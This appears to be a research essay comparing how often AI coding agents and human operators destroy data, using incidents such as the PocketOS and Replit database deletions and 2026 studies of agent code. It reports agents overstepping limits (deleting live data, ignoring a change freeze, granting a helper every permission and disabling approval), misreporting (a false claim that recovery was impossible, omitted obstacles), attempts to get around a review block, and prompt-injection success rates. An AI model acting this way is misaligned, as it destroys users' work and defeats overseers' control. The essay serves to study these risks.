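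Crane puts most of the blame on the two suppliers, Cursor and Railway. Cursor had advertised guardrails that did not stop the agent. Crane faults Railway for the unlimited token, the backup design and a deletion call that required no confirmation. Crane also accuses the whole industry of connecting agents to live systems faster than it builds protections, and writes that this was not "a story about one bad agent or one bad API".

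Railway accepted part of this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through the website, but that deletions through the API (the interface for programs) took effect at once. He contradicts Crane on two points. Railway did offer tokens with narrower powers, although it had not made clear which one to pick. It also kept separate offsite backups, and it recovered all of PocketOS's data, as the company confirmed to Live Science for *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The deletion is still a destructive action in the sense used here, because PocketOS could not undo it from its own console. However, a researcher who recorded the case that weekend, before the recovery, would have entered a loss of three months' data instead of none.

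Commentators disagree about how much the customer was to blame. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* attributes the loss partly to a decision to give an agent access to production. If Crane's account is right, nobody made that decision, because the agent got in with a token meant for something else. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* quotes someone defending the customer by asking whether drivers are at fault when the airbags they paid for turn out not to exist.

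The best evidence that a person could have done the same is that a Railway user apparently did, eleven days earlier. On 13 April, the user had two volumes attached to one database at the same location, which stopped the database from starting. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost*, the user, antjanlaban, reports using the same API call to delete one of them and mistakenly choosing the one with the production data. A Railway employee replied in a duplicate thread, *Postgress volume lost*, that such deletions were immediate and permanent. The command and the missing guardrail were the same in both cases, but the user had a reason to delete a volume and chose the wrong one, while the agent's task did not call for a deletion. The earlier incident supports the blogger's argument that a person would eventually have used such a dangerous command, but it does not show that people and agents misuse it equally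 often.

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If that is true, the deletion was partly a wrong-target error, and the two cases are more alike. But Live Science cautions that models generate such confessions from patterns in text, and that agents may write what is likely to appease the user, so the explanation is weak evidence of what led to the deletion.

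GPT-5.6 Sol's deletions in July 2026 fit a wrong-target error better. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, the investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in a Mac's home directory on 10 July, while Sol was carrying out a cleanup task in a highly autonomous mode of Codex. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux described the most common pattern in a handful of such reports. The agent tried to redefine HOME, a variable that stores the location of the user's personal folder, to point to a temporary directory, and then deleted the real folder by mistake. In these cases the user had given Codex full access, with no sandbox or automatic review. Sottiaux called the deletion an honest mistake, though in Reason's terms it looks like a slip. His statement includes a cause for each column: the user's settings under human error and the agent's command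 under agent error.

In the Replit case, the user had tried to prevent changes. Besides the freeze on changes, Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur testing the agent, had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission, as Wang and colleagues note. The agent deleted a database that held records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune reported in July 2025. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never be possible. The company then began automatically separating development and production databases. If a person erred, it was probably whoever had let an agent in development reach production data, and that is a design decision more than an operator error. The agent also told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version would not work, but he recovered the data. If he could do so from Replit's own console, the deletion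 was not a destructive action as defined here.

Some users blame themselves. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website when the agent erased the live site and its database, which held years of course data. The agent had misidentified which systems were real because of a setup error on a new laptop. Grigorev recovered the data with Amazon's help. He admitted that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks by letting it both make and execute the changes. Wang and colleagues cite the same event as an agent failure.

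The definition of operator error used here can settle some of these cases, because it requires an action to depart from what the person or the procedure intended. Crane meant to create a token for web domains and created one that could delete everything, so that counts as operator error, as does Grigorev's setup error. People who knowingly turn on full access get what they intended, so their choice, even if unwise, is an operator error only if it breaks a procedure they were supposed to follow. Few people who answer a survey about "human error" are likely to make this distinction.

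### When the company and the press disagree

The dispute over Amazon's December 2025 outage is largely about classification. The Financial Times linked the outage to changes that engineers had allowed the AI agent Kiro to make, while Amazon called it user error. Both can be true because Amazon described an earlier step than the newspaper did. An engineer may have given Kiro too much access, and Kiro may then have chosen to delete the environment.

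The newspaper relied on an anonymous source, and Amazon, which sells Kiro, has a reason to prefer an explanation that clears the product. A later episode adds to the doubt. In March 2026, Amazon held a meeting to review several outages of its website and app. Nolan reports that CNBC and the Financial Times saw internal documents that had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that the reference to AI had disappeared before the meeting. Amazon says publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI and that its cause was "unrelated to AI". The company blamed an engineering team's user error, which its systems had allowed to spread further than it should have.

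How Amazon classifies outages also affects its claim that it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. If it records an agent's deletion as user error whenever a person had set the permissions too broadly, it will count few AI errors no matter how often agents delete things.

Accounts of a deleted Swedish television series conflict over whether an AI agent was involved at all. On 14 October 2026 the newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to a server, and that the agent had deleted the fully edited second season of *The Challenge Sverige*. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026), whose headline blamed an agent, reported that the broadcaster, TV4, at first confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and said it knew nothing about AI. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then told Aftonbladet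 that AI was not responsible and that a backup had failed. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4's investigation concluded that human error had caused the deletion and that no AI was involved. The raw footage survived, but editors had to cut the season again, and the premiere moved from November to 2027.

The correction did not fully replace the original story. Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*, gives TV4's explanation under the headline but then says that an AI agent deleted the season. Someone compiling incidents from the text of news articles could easily misclassify this one as agent error. TV4's explanation also lacks detail, since the reports of its investigation do not identify the person or the command. Still, a named executive's denial and an investigation are better evidence than anonymous sources.

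Wang and colleagues count the Swedish report as one of only two, out of 253, that better sources contradicted. They corrected another 76, usually for a number, a date or the name of a model, and could not confirm seven. News reports therefore seem rarely to blame an agent for something a person did. The opposite mistake could be much more common, because the researchers looked for incidents that someone had attributed to an agent and would have missed deletions by agents that companies had reported as human error.

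### Three counting rules

Researchers could assign an incident to the last actor, to everyone who contributed, or to whoever could have prevented it. The table applies each rule to PocketOS and to the S3 outage of 2017, in which an Amazon employee entered a wrong input and removed too many servers. The last two columns show how many of the two incidents each rule would count against an agent and against a person.

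| Rule | PocketOS | Amazon S3 | Agent | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last actor | The agent | The employee | 1 | 1 |
| Everyone who contributed | The agent, Crane, and the designers of Cursor's guardrails and Railway's tokens, deletion call and backups | The employee and the designers of the removal tool | 1 | 2 |
| Whoever could have prevented it (people only) | Railway's designers, and perhaps Crane | The designers of the removal tool, and perhaps the employee | 0 | 2 |

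The last-actor rule treats the two events alike. In both, a person or an agent with enough permission issued a harmful command, and a guardrail was missing. The OECD monitor in effect follows this rule, since its AI-generated reason for listing PocketOS is the agent's "autonomous decision" to delete the database. Oppenheimer and colleagues thought their results would change little whether they blamed the first or the last fault in a chain. At PocketOS the choice would matter a great deal, because the chain began when Crane created the token and ended with the agent.

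The rule also suits a rate per command or per task, because the errors and the exposure then both come from whoever issues the commands. Crane's part in the loss does not belong in such a rate and would need a different denominator, such as the number of tokens that people create.

A company can formally satisfy the rule by making staff click to approve each command. The last actor is then always a person, even when the agent devised the plan and the person barely looked at it. One Amazon engineer told Fortune that people rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". It would be better to attribute the incident to the person or agent that chose the command and record the approval separately. Some cases would still be unclear, such as when a person runs a script that an agent wrote a month earlier.

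Counting everyone who contributed gives a fuller account of how the damage happened. The AI Incident Database comes close to this by recording roles. For Shumer's files, it lists OpenAI as the developer and Shumer as both the deployer and a harmed party, and its page on *Jer Crane* lists Crane as the deployer in the PocketOS incident. A deployer has not necessarily made an error, however, so these entries cannot be used directly as a count of human mistakes. The number of contributors also depends on how far back an investigator looks. AWS had not fully restarted two of the S3 subsystems for years, and an investigator could reasonably include whoever was responsible for that.

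Asking who could have prevented the event helps decide what to fix. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions through the API would also be reversible for 48 hours, which would have protected PocketOS from both a careless person and an agent. AWS's new minimum-capacity check would likewise have blocked the wrong input. But many people could have prevented either event, so the rule needs a standard for how easily they could have done so and what they would have needed to know. For example, Crane could have chosen a narrower token, but only if Railway had made the difference clear.

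The prevention rule also depends on whether agents count among those who could have prevented the damage. If only people count, as in the blogger's "AI didn't delete your database, you did", then agents have an error rate of zero by definition. If agents count too, the PocketOS agent qualifies because it could have stopped and asked. The S3 employee should then count as well, because that person could have checked the input, and both events return to the columns where the last-actor rule put them.

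### How agent mishaps raise the human count

If granting excess permission is an operator error, an agent's deletion can add one event to each column. Suppose people destroy data H times in a year without any agent, and agents destroy data A times, each time with permissions that somebody had set too broadly by mistake. Counting everyone who contributed gives A events for agents and H + A for people. The ratio of agent events to human events is then

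A / (H + A)

The ratio of agent errors to human errors is always below 1 if people working alone cause any deletions, because the human count also includes every deletion by an agent. With 10 deletions by people alone and 5 by agents, the agent count is 5 and the human count is 15, a ratio of 0.33. If agents cause 90 deletions, the counts are 90 and 100, a ratio of 0.9. The human count is still higher, even though agents cause nine times as many deletions as people working alone.

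Uptime's outage survey could double-count incidents in this way. Uptime asks whether human error contributed, so an agent's deletion with a token that a person chose badly would qualify. A rise in the human share over the next few years could therefore come partly from agents. Researchers can avoid the double counting by recording whether a person, an agent or both made an error in each event. They could then see the overlap and leave those events out of the human baseline.

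### People who work through agents

Even a strict last-actor count is unreliable if researchers cannot tell who issued a command. Abdelwahab writes that many people now use Railway through an agent, and that its API handled the PocketOS agent's request exactly as it would have handled an ordinary script's. A log that identifies only the token would not show whether a person or an agent had used it. The support request of 13 April is also ambiguous. Its author writes "I deleted the wrong one" and does not mention an agent, but someone who had told an agent to do the deletion might write the same thing.

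If staff do a fraction m of their work through agents, and a researcher counts everything they do as human, the measured human rate is

measured rate = (1 − m) × human rate + m × agent rate

If people working alone cause 2 destructive actions per 10,000 tasks and agents cause 6, the agents' true rate is three times as high. But if half the tasks in the human baseline were done through agents, the measured human rate is 4, and agents appear only 1.5 times as bad. If 90% were done through agents, the measured human rate is 5.6, almost the same as the agents' rate. The same mixing would hide the agents' advantage if they were safer than people.

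Some companies may already be close to the upper end of that range. Anthropic told Fortune in early 2026 that AI generated between 70% and 90% of its code, and a co-chief executive of Spotify said the company's best developers had not written a line of code since December. These statements are only a rough guide because they concern writing code, not running commands on a live system. But they suggest that staff at such companies now do too little unaided work to supply a large sample of it. The tasks they still do by hand may also be unusually difficult.

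Railway's users have also changed. Abdelwahab writes that they now have a much wider range of experience than the engineers the company designed its product for. If less experienced users make more errors, the human error rate on Railway could rise even if engineers are as careful as before.

Data from before agents were common don't mix human and agent errors, but they describe different systems. The GitLab engineer in 2017 could interrupt the deletion partway through, whereas at Railway in April 2026 a single request removed a whole volume. New guardrails can also make figures out of date within weeks. Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay to its API, which made the call that destroyed PocketOS's database reversible. A rate of permanent deletions measured in April would therefore not apply to people or agents using the same call in May.

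## What happens when the two are put in one unit

Even if researchers agreed on whose error caused each incident, the human and agent figures would still be in different units. The outage surveys give outages per organisation-year, HEART gives failures per attempt, and OpenAI gives flags per task. The conversion is simple arithmetic, but agents come out thousands of times worse than people in one unit and many times better in another.

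### Flags and outages per year

Imagine a firm that gives agents 1,000 coding tasks a day, or 365,000 a year. Suppose 0.019% of them draw a severity-3 flag, the rate Vaughan gives for destructive behavior by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitor graded only the final turn of each task, so this assumes that nothing went wrong earlier. The firm would get

365,000 × 0.00019 ≈ 69 flags a year

The survey-based estimate for people was 0.016 to 0.046 significant outages per organisation-year, or one every 22 to 64 years. In that time the firm's agents would collect

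69 × 22 ≈ 1,500 flags, or 69 × 64 ≈ 4,400 flags

The agent rate is more than a thousand times the human rate, but it measures flagged actions, whereas the human rate measures outages. The two rates would match if one flag in about 1,500 to 4,400 led to a significant outage, but no published figure gives the actual proportion. Agents would cause 15 to 44 times as many outages as people if one flag in 100 led to an outage, and less than a twentieth as many if one in 100,000 did.

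Some flagged actions destroy things without causing an outage. OpenAI describes a case from its own use of Sol in which a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol could not find them where it looked, so it picked three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might have been lost. This was a wrong-target error, but it probably disrupted no customers, so it would not have counted as a significant outage in Uptime's survey.

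The break-even figure also depends on which flags the firm counts. OpenAI (2026) published exact counts for GPT-6 Astra and Sol that cover every kind of severity-3 behavior. Based on those counts, the same firm would see several times as many flags.

| Flags counted | Rate per task | Flags a year | Flags per outage at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, destructive behavior only (Vaughan) | 0.019% | 69 | 1,500 to 4,400 |
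| Astra, any severity-3 behavior | 0.063% | 229 | 5,000 to 14,700 |
| Sol, any severity-3 behavior | 0.135% | 491 | 10,800 to 31,400 |

Astra's rate may be the best guide to current models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a post on the thezvi blog, reports that OpenAI found the GPT-6.2 models released in November performed similarly to Astra on most alignment tests.

The number of tasks matters even more, and 1,000 a day was an arbitrary choice. The break-even number of flags per outage is

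tasks per year × flag rate ÷ human-caused outages per year

At 10 tasks a day, the first row of the table would become 15 to 44 flags per outage, and at 100,000 a day, 150,000 to 440,000. The human figure stays the same because the survey counts each organisation once, whatever its size. The calculation therefore compares a known number of agent tasks with an unknown number of human tasks.

Changing how severe an outage must be to count has a smaller effect. Half the organisations that Donnellan and colleagues surveyed had an outage in three years, counting outages graded as negligible or minimal. That is about 0.23 outages per organisation-year, or 0.21 involving human error if it contributed to 92% of the minor outages too. At that rate, about one flag in 330 would have to cause an outage for agents to match people.

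A single firm would have too few flags to measure the proportion that lead to an outage. If none of its 69 flags in a year led to one, the true proportion could still be as high as about one in 23. To show that it was below one in 1,500, the firm would need about 4,500 flags without an outage, which would take 65 years. OpenAI might already have enough flags. The news article *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that the company's monitor reviews tens of millions of internal agent sessions and flags problems. If it flagged 0.019% of sessions, 30 million sessions would produce about 5,700 flags. OpenAI could estimate the proportion if it also recorded what happened after each flag.

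### The same flags per task

HEART estimates a 0.3% chance that a person will fail when restoring a system by following a procedure. Sol's rate of 0.019% per task is about 16 times lower, so agents now look safer than people.

This comparison is no better than the first. HEART's figure applies to someone who is definitely restoring a system, and every attempt can go wrong. Most coding tasks, such as writing a function or explaining an error message, give an agent little chance to destroy anything. If all of Sol's destructive flags came from a fraction f of its tasks, its rate in those tasks would be

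0.019% ÷ f

This equals HEART's 0.3% when f is about 6%, or one task in 16. If only one task in 100 offered a chance to destroy something, Sol's rate in those tasks would be 1.9%, six times HEART's. OpenAI has not published f.

The rates also cover different events, since HEART's 0.3% includes failures of any kind. Using CREAM's 0.05% for acting on the wrong object reduces Sol's apparent advantage from a factor of 16 to less than 3. On only the tasks with a known hazard, Sol again looks much worse than people, because it failed 17% of attempts in OpenAI's overwriting test.

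| Figure for people | Figure for Sol | How Sol compares |
|---|---|---|
| One significant outage in 22 to 64 years | 69 flags a year at 1,000 tasks a day | 1,500 to 4,400 times worse |
| 0.3% of restorations fail (HEART) | 0.019% of tasks flagged as destructive | 16 times better |
| 0.05% of actions hit the wrong object (CREAM) | 0.019% of tasks flagged as destructive | 2.6 times better |
| 0.3% of restorations fail (HEART) | 17% of tasks with planted changes | 57 times worse |

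Two rates can also be similar by coincidence. Astra had 63 flags per 100,000 tasks, and hospital clinicians had 54 wrong-patient events per 100,000 orders. These rates don't show that Astra is about as careful as a clinician, because placing an order may take seconds while an agent's task can involve hours of work, and most of Astra's flags probably did not involve a wrong target.

Smaller units, such as commands or hours, do not solve the problem. An agent may run dozens of read-only commands before it changes anything, and each one lowers its error rate per command without making the change any safer. Hours are ambiguous because ten agents running side by side for an hour could count as one hour of exposure or ten.

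### Volume and speed

Even if researchers found a fair way to measure error rates per task, agents could have a lower rate than people and still cause more losses, because firms can give them far more work. If a team of people does 5,000 risky tasks a year and destroys data in one of them, a firm using agents with half that error rate on 50,000 tasks a year would lose data five times a year. A larger workload can also cancel out improvements in the models. Astra drew 0.47 times as many flags as Sol on the same tasks, so a firm that switched from Sol to Astra and slightly more than doubled its number of tasks would get as many flags as before. Whether the firm is worse off depends on the value of the additional work, which an error rate doesn't measure.

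Speed affects how much damage each error does before anyone can stop it. People can also do damage quickly. The GitLab engineer lost about 300 GB in a second or two, and the script that Atlassian's engineers ran deleted about 38 sites a minute. If the script worked at a steady pace, it had deleted about 300 sites when the first customer complained eight minutes in. Someone deleting one site a minute by hand would have deleted eight. But people usually need time to write a script, and at Atlassian colleagues reviewed it before it ran. An agent can plan and act without these delays, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

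A monitor that flags problems within 30 minutes would be too late to prevent such a deletion, though it could stop the agent from doing more damage. User supervision is also unreliable. OpenAI advised users to supervise Sol, particularly in long sessions, but Mowshowitz replied that users increasingly do not, and that working without supervision is the whole idea of an agent. Users who read only the final message may also learn of a problem late. In OpenAI's tests, the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work.

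A check before a command runs can work at an agent's speed. OpenAI's Codex has one called Auto-review, in which a second model judges certain commands that would run outside the sandbox and can block them. In OpenAI's tests at the highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to get around a block in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating a similar command, and Astra never did.

### Errors that happen together

An average also doesn't show whether errors happen on the same day. Two administrators at different firms may both type a wrong command, but their slips are seldom related. Thousands of firms may use the same AI model, and a flaw in it can affect many of them at once. The error with the HOME variable, for example, recurred among the users whose files Sol deleted in July 2026, and the agents that Wang and colleagues tested usually repeated their errors in the same situation.

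Suppose 1,000 firms each do one risky task a day, and each task has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a loss. The firms together average one loss a day. If people do the work and their errors are independent, the worst day in a typical year has about five losses. Now suppose agents do the work and all share a flaw that is triggered only under certain conditions, such as an update to a tool they all use.

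| Pattern of errors | Average losses a day | Worst day of the year |
|---|---|---|
| People, independent errors | 1 | About 5 |
| Agents, flaw triggered on one day in 100, when 10% of them fail | 1 | About 110 |
| Agents, flaw triggered on one day in 1,000, when all of them fail | 1 | No losses in about 70% of years, 1,000 in the rest |

Statisticians measure this effect with the correlation ρ, which is 0 if one failure makes another no more likely and 1 if all the agents fail or succeed together. For n tasks with an error probability p, the variance of the daily total is

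n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

If errors are independent, the variance in this example is about 1. In the middle row, the correlation between errors is only about 0.1, but over 1,000 tasks that raises the variance to about 100. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, rises from about 1 loss a day to about 10.

This matters most to those who must handle many losses at once, such as a cloud provider or an insurer. Atlassian's recovery in 2022 was slow because it had to restore hundreds of sites at the same time. A firm that runs one agent faces the same average loss either way, although help may be harder to get when many other firms need it on the same day.

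Attackers can also make many agents fail together by hiding instructions in material the agents will read. OpenAI tested 1,810 such attacks, some of which aimed to destroy data. It estimated a 27.0% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Sol, and an 8.5% chance against Astra.

People's errors are not fully independent, because people share tools and procedures. A Railway user and the PocketOS agent both destroyed data through the same unguarded call within two weeks. A shared flaw is also easier to fix than many people's separate habits. The confirmation policy that reduced Sol's destructive actions to 0.0% in OpenAI's workplace tests is only a change to the agent's instructions that a developer can make for every user at once.

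### Different access

Firms usually decide whom to trust before giving out production access, so the people whose errors reach live data are not a random sample of staff. New employees may start with fewer permissions, and managers can withdraw access from someone careless. A low error rate among administrators partly reflects that selection. Agents' access ranges from a sandbox to a full machine, and the same model is often used in both.

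Averaging across these settings can mislead in either direction. Suppose a firm's agents cause one permanent loss per 10,000 tasks, and 90% of those tasks run in a sandbox where no permanent loss is possible. The rate among the remaining tasks, where agents have full access, is then one in 1,000. If the firm compares its overall average with the rate for administrators who all have full access, its agents will look ten times safer than they are with that access. If it compares agents that have full access with employees who have almost none, its agents will look less safe than they would beside employees with the same access.

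Researchers could compare agents and people who have equal permissions, but an agent may change the permissions during the task. OpenAI describes a flagged case in which a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper to monitor and fix failing code checks. Astra enabled every available action across the helper's chat, source-control and task-system connections, turned off approval for individual actions, and scheduled it to run. A study that recorded only the permissions the user intended would have put the helper in the wrong permission group.

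### Choosing who does the work

A firm still has to make the comparison, because either a person or an agent will make the next change to its database. If the firm doesn't estimate the risks, it will choose between them by habit or price. A rough estimate is enough if every plausible value would lead to the same decision.

The most useful unit for that decision is a completed job of a particular kind, done with the permissions and guardrails that the person or agent would actually have. A firm needs jobs done, rather than a set number of commands run or hours worked. This unit also covers jobs that an agent gives up on, which a person then has to do and may get wrong.

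Suppose a firm changes the structure of its live databases 500 times a year. A person destroys data once in 5,000 of these jobs, and an agent once in 2,000 attempts. The agent fails to finish one job in five, and a person takes over. The expected losses per year are

People: 500 ÷ 5,000 = 0.10

Agent: 500 ÷ 2,000 + 100 ÷ 5,000 = 0.27

If an average loss costs $200,000, using the agent adds $34,000 a year in expected losses, or $68 per job. The firm gains if the agent saves more than that in labour. But the agent's error rate could be four times higher or lower than estimated. At the higher rate the added cost is $368 per job, and at the lower rate the agent causes fewer losses than people do. If the agent saves $500 a job, the firm should use it anywhere in that range and doesn't need a better estimate to decide, but if it saves only $50, the firm needs better data. A firm that could not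 survive a single loss should not rely on an average cost, and should first make sure that no person or agent can delete its only copy.

The firm could estimate the agent's rate by replaying its own past jobs. According to OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*, this method has a one-time infrastructure cost and can then reuse old conversations and automated graders. OpenAI tested it by preregistering predictions of how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would show 20 kinds of undesirable behavior in real use. The human rate is harder to estimate because, at 500 jobs a year and one loss per 5,000 jobs, the firm's administrators would destroy data only about once a decade.

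## Studies that measure people and agents the same way

When a study applies the same measure to people and agents doing the same kind of work, their results can be compared without converting units. Several studies from 2026 do this, but all of them examine code rather than live operations. Most look at pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes that a project's maintainers can review before merging. Agents did better than people in one of the four main studies, worse in two and about the same in the fourth.

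### Breaking changes and later fixes

In *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) counted potential breaking changes, which are edits that could stop other code from working, such as renaming a function or removing one of its parameters. They used the Python projects in AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by agents and people. For each patch (the changes to one file), a tool reconstructed the code before and after the edit and parsed both versions into syntax trees, which lay out the classes, functions and parameters. It then searched for 17 patterns of removal, modification or addition. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 94 detections, and each confirmed more than 93% of them.

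The tool found potential breaking changes in 3.45% of 23,333 agent patches and 7.40% of 36,991 human patches. These changes affected 11.3% of the agents' pull requests and 21.18% of the human ones. But the human pull requests contained about 36 patches each and the agents' about 5, so each human pull request had many more chances to break something. The difference per patch also depends on relatively few large changes. The 2,733 potentially breaking patches by people came from at most about 300 pull requests, an average of at least nine each, while the agents' affected pull requests averaged about 1.5.

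Agents did worse on three of the five types of task:

| Type of task | Agent patches | Human patches |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance improvements | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores (routine upkeep) | 9.35% | 4.95% |

The overall human rate of 7.40% is higher than the human rate for every type except new features. New features must therefore make up at least 85% of the human patches, so the overall comparison is mostly about them. A different mix of work could reverse the result. In a project with only new features and chores, agents would have the higher overall rate if chores made up more than about 52% of the patches.

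A breaking change is not necessarily an error, since a maintainer may remove an outdated function on purpose. The tool did not check whether anyone still used the function. Maintainers may also be more willing to redesign an interface themselves than to let an agent do it, which would raise the human rate without any carelessness.

A second study used the same collection and got the opposite result. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) counted how many merged pull requests needed a fix within 30 days. They searched for later bug fixes to the same files and used a language model to judge whether each one repaired something the earlier change had introduced. A researcher checked 60 of the fixes the model had accepted and found that the model was right about 54. Fixes followed 3.68% of 2,012 agent merges and 2.34% of 4,063 human ones. Within the same projects,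 the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

### Vulnerabilities per line

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers used coding agents on public projects. A tool the developers had installed recorded each session and noted who wrote each line of the resulting commit (a saved set of changes). The researchers ran Semgrep, a program that searches for known insecure patterns, on the code before and after each commit and counted the new findings.

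In the data to September 2026, commits written entirely by people introduced 0.12 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines. The rate was 0.15 when people and agents both contributed and 0.47 when an agent wrote more than 99% of the lines. In the first release of the data, in April, the rates were 0.08, 0.14 and 0.76. The agent rate therefore fell from about nine times the human rate to about four times, while the number of sessions more than tripled. Better agents could explain some of this drop, but so could the wider range of projects and products in the later data.

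One Semgrep rule accounts for 33% of the findings. It flags build scripts that refer to outside code by a label that the code's owner can later point at different code, which is a weakness but seldom an immediate danger. Agents also fixed more vulnerabilities than people did, with 0.52 fixes per 1,000 lines in the April data compared with 0.04 for people. After subtracting fixes, agents added 0.24 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines and people added 0.04.

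Every session involved an agent, so the human figure isn't a baseline for unaided work. Even when people wrote all the code, they could use the agent to explain it, find bugs or run version-control commands.

### Infrastructure code

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026), which examined 349,156 pull requests, is the study closest to live operations. Infrastructure code describes servers, networks, databases and permissions in files, and a tool such as Terraform creates, changes or deletes the real resources to match. A bad edit can destroy a database when someone applies it.

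Barrak and colleagues separated disclosed agents, which open pull requests under their own name or signature, from silent agents, which leave traces only in the commits of pull requests that a developer submits. They paired each Terraform pull request involving an agent with the human one closest in time from the same project. The two were at most 90 days apart and, where possible, similar in size. The main analysis has 2,645 pairs that changed settings for Amazon's cloud.

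Within these pairs, the researchers looked for six wasteful or poorly organised configurations, such as oversized servers or logs kept indefinitely. Agents introduced at least one of these in 10.4% of their pull requests, and people did so in 10.3% (odds ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.25). Both members of a pair had such a problem 3.4 times as often as chance would predict, which suggests that a project's habits matter more than who writes the change.

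Permissions are more relevant to deleted databases, since an agent or person with too much access can do more damage. Permissions were broadened in 9.8% of human pull requests, 14.2% of those from silent agents and 9.5% of those from disclosed agents. These percentages come from the wider, unpaired data and are too uncertain to establish a difference. A task may also require broader permissions.

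Barrak and colleagues also estimated the share of changes that would destroy a resource holding data or force its replacement. It was 8.5% for people, 4.5% for silent agents and 1.6% for disclosed agents. The researchers call this result tentative because their validation sample contained only three real cases. The shares also include planned deletions and proposals that nobody applied, so the higher figure for people does not show that they destroy more data by accident.

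### Why the results point different ways

| Study | What counts | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferdous and colleagues | Patches with a potential breaking change | 3.45% | 7.40% |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Merged pull requests that needed a fix within 30 days | 3.68% | 2.34% |
| Baumann and colleagues | Vulnerabilities introduced per 1,000 lines | 0.47 | 0.12 |
| Barrak and colleagues | Pull requests that introduced a wasteful configuration | 10.4% | 10.3% |

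The studies disagree partly because people and agents get different tasks. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents' pull requests in AIDev were smaller than human ones and named task selection as a possible reason. In the infrastructure data, agents' pull requests were about four times larger than human ones. Maintainers merged 87.4% of silent agents' infrastructure changes and 78.9% of human ones, but within the same project they merged the agents' changes 4 percentage points less often. Silent agents had the higher overall rate because they worked more in projects where maintainers accept most changes from anyone.

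Reviewers also filter pull requests from agents and people differently. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared agent and human pull requests that the same maintainers had reviewed. A third party approved 35% of the agent pull requests and 53% of the human ones, and maintainers merged nearly all the approved ones in both groups. Of those without third-party approval, 61% of the human pull requests were still merged, usually by their author, compared with 12% of the agent ones. By these figures, about 36% of merged human changes had no third-party approval, compared with 19% of merged agent changes.

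An approval can come from a program. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, among reviewed pull requests in the same projects, 25.21% of those written by humans and 8.08% of those written by agents had been reviewed only by people. A study of merged changes therefore measures the author and the review together, but Ferdous and colleagues did not restrict their sample to merged changes.

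The four outcomes are also different events. A change can preserve every function's name and parameters and still contain a bug, so agents could break fewer interfaces but need more fixes. The number of fixes also depends on whether somebody notices a bug and chooses to repair it. In 69.6% of the later fixes to agent merges, the agent that made the original change also opened the fix. If fixing takes agents little effort, they may repair small faults that a person would leave alone.

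Some of the "human" work probably came from agents. Barrak and colleagues found agent traces in 12.3% of the infrastructure changes that seemed to come from people, after removing routine automation such as dependency updates. AIDev mainly identifies agents that disclose themselves, so its human group may contain similar work. That would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

### The missing comparison on live systems

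No published study appears to have given human operators and AI agents the same maintenance or repair tasks on a live system. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) comes closest. Ten professionals and several agents searched for security weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines that staff and students were using. People and agents worked from the same kind of virtual machine. The researchers saw no unsafe activity from any participant, and their definition of unsafe activity included causing service outages and permanently deleting data.

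Seeing no unsafe activity among only ten people is compatible with a true rate of about 30% per engagement. Accidents were less likely under the study's conditions because the rules prohibited destructive actions, a researcher watched the agents at all times and could stop them, and the agents' accounts had only a student's permissions. The study also tested breaking into a network, which is a different job from running one.

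Existing agent benchmarks could be used to compare people with agents. *SREGym* (2026) tests agents on faults in a running system, and the agents resolved between 40.4% and 78.5% of them, depending on the agent and model. *Incident-Arena* (2026) has 20 realistic operations tasks. GPT-6 Astra achieved the best score, 65%, and common failures included actions that the agent was not permitted to take. If engineers attempted the same tasks under the same rules, researchers could compare how often people and agents take unpermitted actions.

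*Trains but Doesn't Learn* (2026) shows on a very small scale that people and agents can take the same test. Two engineers and a group of agents worked through the same scenarios for training and delivering AI models, and the same automated checks graded everyone. On one set of five ambiguous requests, the engineers once delivered a faulty result without noticing, while the cheaper agents did so two to five times. The engineers used a coding assistant, so the test did not measure unaided human performance.

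### A design for the missing human arm

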